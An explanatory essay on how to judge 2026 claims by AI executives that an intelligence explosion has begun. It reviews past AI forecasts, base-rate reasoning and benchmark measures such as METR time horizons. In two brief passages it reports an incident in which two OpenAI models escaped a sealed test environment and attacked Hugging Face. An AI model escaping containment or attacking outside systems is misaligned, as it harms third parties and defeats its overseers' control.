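# Forecasting the singularity: how to judge claims that an intelligence explosion has begun

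## What does it mean to say that an intelligence explosion has begun?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. "Singularity" is a looser term for the point at which machine-driven change outpaces human understanding. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and for decades both were speculation about the future. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to describe them as happening now.

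In early January, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and the AI company xAI, told the podcast *Moonshots* that "we have entered the technological singularity". He likened it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. LaPresse (2026) reported the remark as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. By the end of the month he sounded more cautious. AI agents had started posting to one another on a new social network called Moltbook, and Fortune (2026) reported that Musk called this "just the very early stages of the singularity".

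On 19 May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said the company had debated the line beforehand. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". Amodei urged lawmakers in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to regulate the most powerful models before the technology got further ahead of them.

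The plainest statement came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July. "This is the moment." Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the remark alongside the incident and a new post by Musk, who wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Altman made a slightly weaker claim on a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December, agreeing with "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

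### Good's inference and the step it leaves out

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, both quote this passage. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

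Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion is too strong, because it also requires design speed to grow faster than the work each improvement takes. Improvements tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, so progress speeds up. If each takes three times as much work, it arrives in one and a half times the time, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than its maker. Researchers now express this balance as a number, r, whose value is unsettled.

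The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its best-known formulation in 1993. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, summarize it as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Unlike Good's inference, this definition depends partly on what observers can predict or control. That makes claims of a singularity harder to test, because people fail to predict things for many reasons besides rapid change. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book popularized the term, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that there is still no agreed measurable threshold.

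### Definitions, and how the loop is supposed to work

"Intelligence explosion" is better defined than "singularity". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines it as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The definition specifies a cause and roughly how large the acceleration must be. It does not require that events become unpredictable to humans or that humans merge with machines. Three years of progress in three months would be a twelvefold speed-up, so a doubling of the pace falls well short. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede in a note that stating precisely what would count as an explosion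 is "tricky", and they leave it to future work.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones, with little human direction. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whether that takes years or weeks. Usage of this term also varies, and Fortune (2025) described takeoff as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, which would make it a starting point rather than a period.

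The "self" in RSI misleads people. In the process that Chan and colleagues describe, each model helps build a better successor. Riemer and Peter object that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, because a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay frozen while the model runs. That is correct about any single model, but a model with frozen weights can still write the code that trains the next one. The stronger part of their objection is that people still start and steer every round. Axios also observed in August that humans choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

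Chan and colleagues focus on a feedback loop that involves only software. It starts when AI systems become good at AI R&D, the research and engineering by which companies make and improve AI. Since a company can run many copies of a system at once, its effective research workforce grows. They estimate that, with expert-level systems at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The AI systems look for better algorithms, better training data and code that gets more out of the same chips. These improvements go into the next generation of systems, which take over the research in greater numbers or with greater skill, and the cycle repeats.

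Software matters most here because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but AI could differ in how much of the work machines take over, since each advance would then speed up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. Four frictions could slow this feedback loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time (a large training run can last three months or more). The evidence that the loop would overcome these frictions seems preliminary and mixed.

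### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who announces that the explosion has begun may have any of the following in mind.

1. AI companies use AI in AI R&D.
2. AI makes their researchers more productive.
3. AI progress as a whole is faster as a result.
4. The pace of progress is still rising.
5. The rise now sustains itself.

Each claim builds on those before it, and none of them follows from those before it. They also call for quite different evidence.

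Records of who or what wrote the code are enough to establish claim 1, which hardly anyone disputes. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all coding work.

Claim 2 requires a comparison with the same work done without AI. The share of code written by AI doesn't provide this comparison. If AI writes four fifths of the code but engineers spend the hours they save on checking it, the gain is small. Output per person is a better measure, though it depends on what one counts. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, reports that each Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023. But lines of code are an input to research, and this increase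 may not have produced an eightfold increase in findings.

Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2, for two reasons. First, AI does not speed up all of the work. If AI made half of a project instantaneous and the other half took as long as ever, the whole project would go only twice as fast. Second, companies have bought far more chips over the same years, so faster progress might have little to do with AI's help. Supporting claim 3 therefore requires measuring the pace before and after, and working out how much of the difference AI caused. The evaluation group METR attempted this in its outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026.

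Even if claim 3 is true, the result may be a valuable one-time speed-up rather than an explosion. For example, a company that gives all its researchers a better tool may work at twice its old pace from then on but never get any faster. To establish claim 4, one has to see the pace increase repeatedly, which requires comparing at least three periods, while two can be enough for claim 3.

Claim 5 is the hardest, and the one that matters for an explosion. Chan and colleagues borrow a definition from Tom Cunningham and co-authors, who call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", that is, with no additional human labour or training compute. These inputs are growing quickly, and no company will freeze them to test this, so the evidence has to be indirect. Claim 5 would not be quite enough on its own, because a self-sustaining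 rise could still be gentle, and Chan and colleagues also require an explosion to be large. In September 2026 they judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

In public argument, people often use evidence for one claim to support a later one. For example, the June article traces the sudden popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to an Anthropic report on code and productivity, which is evidence for claims 1 and 2. OpenAI then wrote that it, too, saw "early signs" of RSI. Many observers replied that agents carrying out engineers' requests are still far from running the whole enterprise.

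An earlier example is more instructive because it moves from a weaker claim to a stronger one within a few lines. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that scientists report being two or three times more productive with AI, which is claim 2 supported by hearsay. A few sentences later, he calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He grants that this differs from an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. But larvae normally grow into adults, so "larval" suggests that claim 2 will develop into claim 5, which is the point in dispute.

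### Which claims did the company heads make?

Amodei's statement is the easiest to classify. He writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies, which is claim 1. The "exponential" refers to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computing power. This growth is fast but steady, with about as many doublings each year as the year before, and Amodei credits it to computing power. So he isn't making any of claims 3 to 5 when he uses the phrase. He also forecasts that a year or two more of the same would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and says that AI's ability to build better AI "may" supercharge economic growth further, but in neither case does he say that an intelligence explosion has begun.

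Hassabis's claim that we are in the foothills of the singularity is too vague to classify. He told Albergotti that the singularity "means the era that we're in", and under that definition the claim can't be wrong. A month later, in a conversation reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would realise it ten years from now, which means the claim can't be tested until about 2036. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports a firmer prediction, that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive within four years. That forecast is about how capable AI will be, and it can at least be checked.

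Musk's reasons do not match his announcement. In January he attributed AI's growth to better algorithms, chips and data, but chips and data are outside inputs, which claim 5 excludes. His Moltbook remark was about a social network, which has no bearing on any of the five claims. His July post responded to a list of striking results, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reproduced in *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*. The list included a counterexample to an 87-year-old conjecture in mathematics, the refutation of another that had stood for 80 years, and the attack on Hugging Face. These results show what the best models can do, but not how fast the models are improving or why.

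Critics have not always addressed the right claims either. Marcus complains, fairly, that none of the executives has defined the term, then tries several definitions: technology beyond human control, a merger with machines, a future nobody can foresee, and an intelligence above any human's. He finds that AI meets none of them. For the last, he uses a list of ten tasks that an AI equal to the best humans should manage, and counts at most two as done. This may well be evidence that Good's ultraintelligent machine does not yet exist. But it does not affect claims 3 to 5, because AI could speed up AI research while failing at most of the tasks on such a list.

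Altman's July remark is too vague to classify on its own. He added only that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at the lunch table, where, on Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, the subject was superintelligent AI. If so, the remark was about how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, nevertheless reported it as a claim that AI can now improve itself, setting off rapid progress. That is close to claim 5, but Altman doesn't say it in any of the words Zahn quotes. The context of the December remark makes it clearer. Sanders reports that Altman described "full RSI" as a button still to be pushed and was not very confident that pushing it would go well for people, so he seems to have been denying that claim 5 was true yet. Altman therefore said in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, in July 2026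 that the singularity had arrived, and in December that it was due the next morning.

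## How have earlier announcements and forecasts about transformative AI turned out?

Predictions of machines as capable as people go back to the 1950s, and the most quoted ones came from the founders of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs with Allen Newell, said in a talk that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. The published version, which Newell co-wrote, also predicted that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem. None of this had happened by 1967. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a chess match in 1997.

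In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the line in a book in 1965, so the deadline was 1980 or, counting from the reprint, 1985. The machines of the early 1980s came nowhere near it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, traced this and other famous predictions to their sources and found that people often exaggerate how extreme the predictions were. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. This softens his forecast about employment more than his forecast about technology, because a person can have a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at everything, just as a lawyer may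 hire a typist who types more slowly than she does.

I. J. Good put dates on the intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (1972 to 1989), and that an explosion would follow. In 1962 he named 1978 and estimated the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years. His date had slipped 16 years in eight, and his last range ended in 2004.

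The most notorious prediction of the period is one that Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, may never have made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years and would then educate itself to genius level within months, which would have meant an explosion by about 1978. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about, credited the robot with abilities it did not have, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky certainly did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" "within a generation". It had not been solved a generation later, in the mid-1990s.

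### A boom and a rumour

The AI boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to narrow tasks. The American computer maker DEC estimated that one such program, which configured customers' orders, saved it $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The project ended in the early 1990s without producing them, and by then many American AI firms had also failed.

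The expert systems boom of the 1980s does not really belong with the failed predictions of human-level AI, though people often list it there. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about profitable narrow programs. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power instead of drawing on expert systems. At a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would happen if expectations ran too high.

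The rumours about Q* ("Q-star") are closer to the announcements of 2026, because they were about something that had supposedly already happened. On 22 November 2023, in the week that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some staff believed that the project, Q*, might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. The reported evidence was that a model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge cited a source who said the board never received one.

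No general intelligence appeared in the following months. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Reuters had already linked the work behind it to Q*, and other developers soon adopted the approach. The insiders seem to have found something important but misjudged what it was, so their claim is hard to count as simply true or false.

### Studies of old predictions

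Famous quotations are a poor sample of early forecasts, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. The earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, suggests that most were more cautious. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. About three quarters thus expected to wait more than two decades, even though the survey took place during what Muehlhauser regards as the peak of the hype, 1956 to 1973. No such computer existed by 2022, so the largest group was right.

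The best-known attempt at a systematic count of AI predictions is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned a 50% chance. He and Sotala then compared the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave.

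Armstrong and Sotala found that people most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two distributions looked almost identical, and both resembled that of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They also tested the popular joke that predictors always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

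The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) pointed out that the published dataset did not record expertise. It recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", meaning roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the label as "this person is an expert", and they accepted the correction. Because of this mistake, Good, Ray Kurzweil and three other people appeared in both groups, which made it less surprising that the groups agreed.

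Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The data are sparse, but they suggest that predictions vary a good deal with the kind of expert, and that those who chose to work on general AI were the most optimistic, as would be expected if optimism leads people into the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this as one of two plausible sources of bias toward early dates, the other being that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still rates predictions about AI as somewhat informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

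The clustering remained after the correction, but it is weaker evidence of error than it looks. A prediction can have failed by 2012 only if its date came before 2012, so a list of failures leaves out nearly all long-range predictions, and it is no surprise that the failed ones were for about 20 years ahead. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a cleaned-up version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. A forecast of "in 20 years" from one of those interviews meant 2031 or 2032, so nobody can call it wrong yet.

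The studies do support the claims that early dates were common among the most outspoken people and that experts disagreed by decades. Muehlhauser also thinks that someone at the time could have known better. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected to find it poor, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers mostly ignored it. Dreyfus based his critique on the limits of those particular methods, so it does not automatically apply to systems built differently.

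### Forecasters have lately been too slow

In recent years forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

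| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four forecasts missed badly, particularly the superforecasters', but all of them depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a single surprise could account for the whole table. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Across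 all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

Other scorings from the same years are similarly mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which covers forecasts on a public prediction site, found no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of AI experts and judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

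Even people who expected rapid progress were sometimes too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, half of whom thought machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on some benchmarks. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing real software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and far too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

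The gap widened in 2026. In October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had forecast faster progress than most, scored his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, even the most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters had forecasts for 2030 that started at 60% on the test's hard problems.

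Forecasts of task length and revenue were also too low. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours 80% of the time. AI passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the earlier survey, made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. By 5 March, her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

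The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

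Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of its comparisons depended heavily on which version of the forecast was used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's model when used as intended, but 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Todd reports that the overall figure was 70% to 90% by autumn 2026, which made *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of its time.

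Todd also found that the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks high-profile predictions, reaches a harsher verdict in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The four it marks as missed include Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. Amodei's miss was much smaller than Musk's. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026, so he was early by months, at least about his own company.

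These results make it somewhat more likely that an explosion has begun, since anyone who expected slow progress has been wrong several times and should now take fast progress more seriously. The writer Ramez Naam, who argues that an explosion is not in sight, conceded in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. But a benchmark score that beats the forecast shows only that models improved faster than people expected, not why they did.

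We have also learned very little from people's accuracy on short-range questions about whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100. Among the 421 forecasters for 2025, those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they measure something far from the ability to run a research laboratory.

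### Which record should one count?

One reasonable starting point for judging a new announcement is the base rate, or how often such claims have turned out true before. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 20 announcements that transformative AI had arrived, and all 20 were false. A base rate of 0 out of 20 would make the next announcement certainly false, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from 20 cases.

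A standard remedy is the rule of succession, due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then adjusts for what has happened. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in 20 trials, the estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

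The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what counts as a trial is hard because any event belongs to many classes with different track records. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

| Reference class | Trials | Successes | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements of transformative AI (illustrative) | 20 | 0 | 1/22 = 4.5% |
| Dated predictions that had already come due in Armstrong and Sotala's collection | 15 | 0 | 1/17 = 5.9% |
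| Settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger | 5 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| Years since Good's 1965 paper | 61 | 0 | 1/63 = 1.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the last gives the chance that an explosion begins in the coming year, while the others concern whether a person's claim is true. The third rests on five cases that somebody picked because they had attracted a lot of attention. Most of the historical cases are forecasts that something would happen within some number of years, whereas the claim at issue in 2026 is that it has happened or is happening now. Past claims of that kind are scarcer. Simon's remark about machines that think is one, the Q* rumour is arguably another, and OpenAI staff made a smaller one in October 2025 when they mistakenly announced that a model had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With so few cases, the result of Laplace's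 formula depends mostly on the starting assumption.

That assumption is also questionable. With no trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is high for such a large claim. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which lowers the 4.5% to 2.4%. The trials also need to be separate. If the 20 announcements came from five people who each made the same claim four times, it may be fairer to count five failures, which raises the probability to 1/7, or 14%.

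Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. If research brings an explosion closer, then a year in which thousands of people work on AI with enormous computers should count for more than a year in the 1970s. Suppose next year brings a third as much research effort as all previous years combined. Laplace's rule, applied to units of effort, then gives about a 25% chance that the explosion starts that year, compared with 1.6% when applied to calendar years. I would not put much trust in either figure. Both come from the same history of no explosions, so the gap between them shows how little this method can settle by itself.

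### "They were always wrong before"

People most often cite this record to argue that announcements of transformative AI have always been wrong over the past seventy years, so current ones are wrong too.

Before an event that can happen only once, every prediction of it whose date has come will have failed. A perfect run of failures therefore doesn't show whether the event is about to happen or never will. For example, people had been predicting since 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion. Every prediction whose date had come had failed by February 1996, when the champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue by four games to two. Deep Blue won the rematch fifteen months later.

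The passing of time without an intelligence explosion does provide some evidence, though. It can lower the chance that one ever happens while raising the chance that one happens soon. Someone in 1966 might have thought there was a 50% chance that it would never happen, and spread the other 50% evenly over the next hundred years, 5% to each decade. Sixty years without one rule out 30 percentage points and leave 70, of which 20 belong to the remaining four decades. The chance that it ever happens has fallen from 50% to 29%, but the chance that it happens in the next ten years has risen from 5% to 7%, because the coming decade is now a larger share of what is left. Someone who had spread the 50% over a thousand years would hardly have changed their estimates. The number of false predictions made in the meantime doesn't affect any of these calculations.

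False predictions affect how much we should believe the people who make them. An announcement that an intelligence explosion has begun is good evidence if it is much more probable when one has begun than when one hasn't. Forecasters call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Suppose that company heads would certainly announce an explosion if one began, and that in a year without one there is an 80% chance that they announce it anyway. The ratio is then 1 to 0.8, or 1.25, and a listener who started at 5% should move to about 6%. If the chance of a false announcement were only 5% a year, the ratio would be 20 and the same listener should move to about 51%.

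Past behaviour is the best guide to which of these is nearer the truth, and the record on undated announcements is not encouraging. Altman's remarks of July and December 2026 cannot both have been right, unless he changed what he meant by "singularity". The same executives have a better record when they predict a measurable result by a specific date, and it is reasonable to expect those results a year later than predicted.

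## Can a progress curve show that an explosion has started?

A progress curve plots the capability of the best AI models against their release dates. An intelligence explosion means a large rise in the pace of progress, so it should make the curve steeper. But the change would become visible only after a delay, and the curve would not identify its cause. The two measures that dominate the public debate are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI.

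### How METR measures time horizons

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The model typically finishes several times faster.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A METR researcher gave examples in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal representations of words takes an engineer about eight hours.

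METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. Where it has no reliable times it uses expert estimates. It then runs each AI model on each task about six times, and a program marks the attempts. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

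Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A better model has a higher *α*, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side equals zero.

A model with a horizon of 64 minutes and a *β* of 0.6 succeeds on 77% of 16-minute tasks and on 23% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, a fifth as long, so a horizon means little unless the success rate is given.

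A model may consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

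### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. A single benchmark therefore can't show whether progress in 2026 is faster than it was in 2022. The ECI avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, even though few models have been tested on all of them.

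The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has one number for its ability, *θ*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *b*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so models go quickly from failing it to saturating it. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the known scores.

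The important step is linking tests through models that took both. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%. On a newer, harder test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. If both tests have a steepness of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B. That places C four units above A, although the two never took the same test. The result depends on B's scores reflecting its ability equally well on both tests. If B's developer had trained it specifically for the old test, the estimates for both B and C would be too high.

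The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions. When Epoch built a similar index for mathematics, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's lead is larger on a mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on a software version, and a single number can't represent both orderings.

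### Why the unit matters

Whether progress looks "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on how one plots it. A horizon that doubles every four months traces an exponential curve in hours, but a straight line if the chart gives each doubling the same height. Similarly, in the ECI formula above, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so if the index rises in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially.

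Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. Judging whether one model was a bigger advance than another requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are.

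In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

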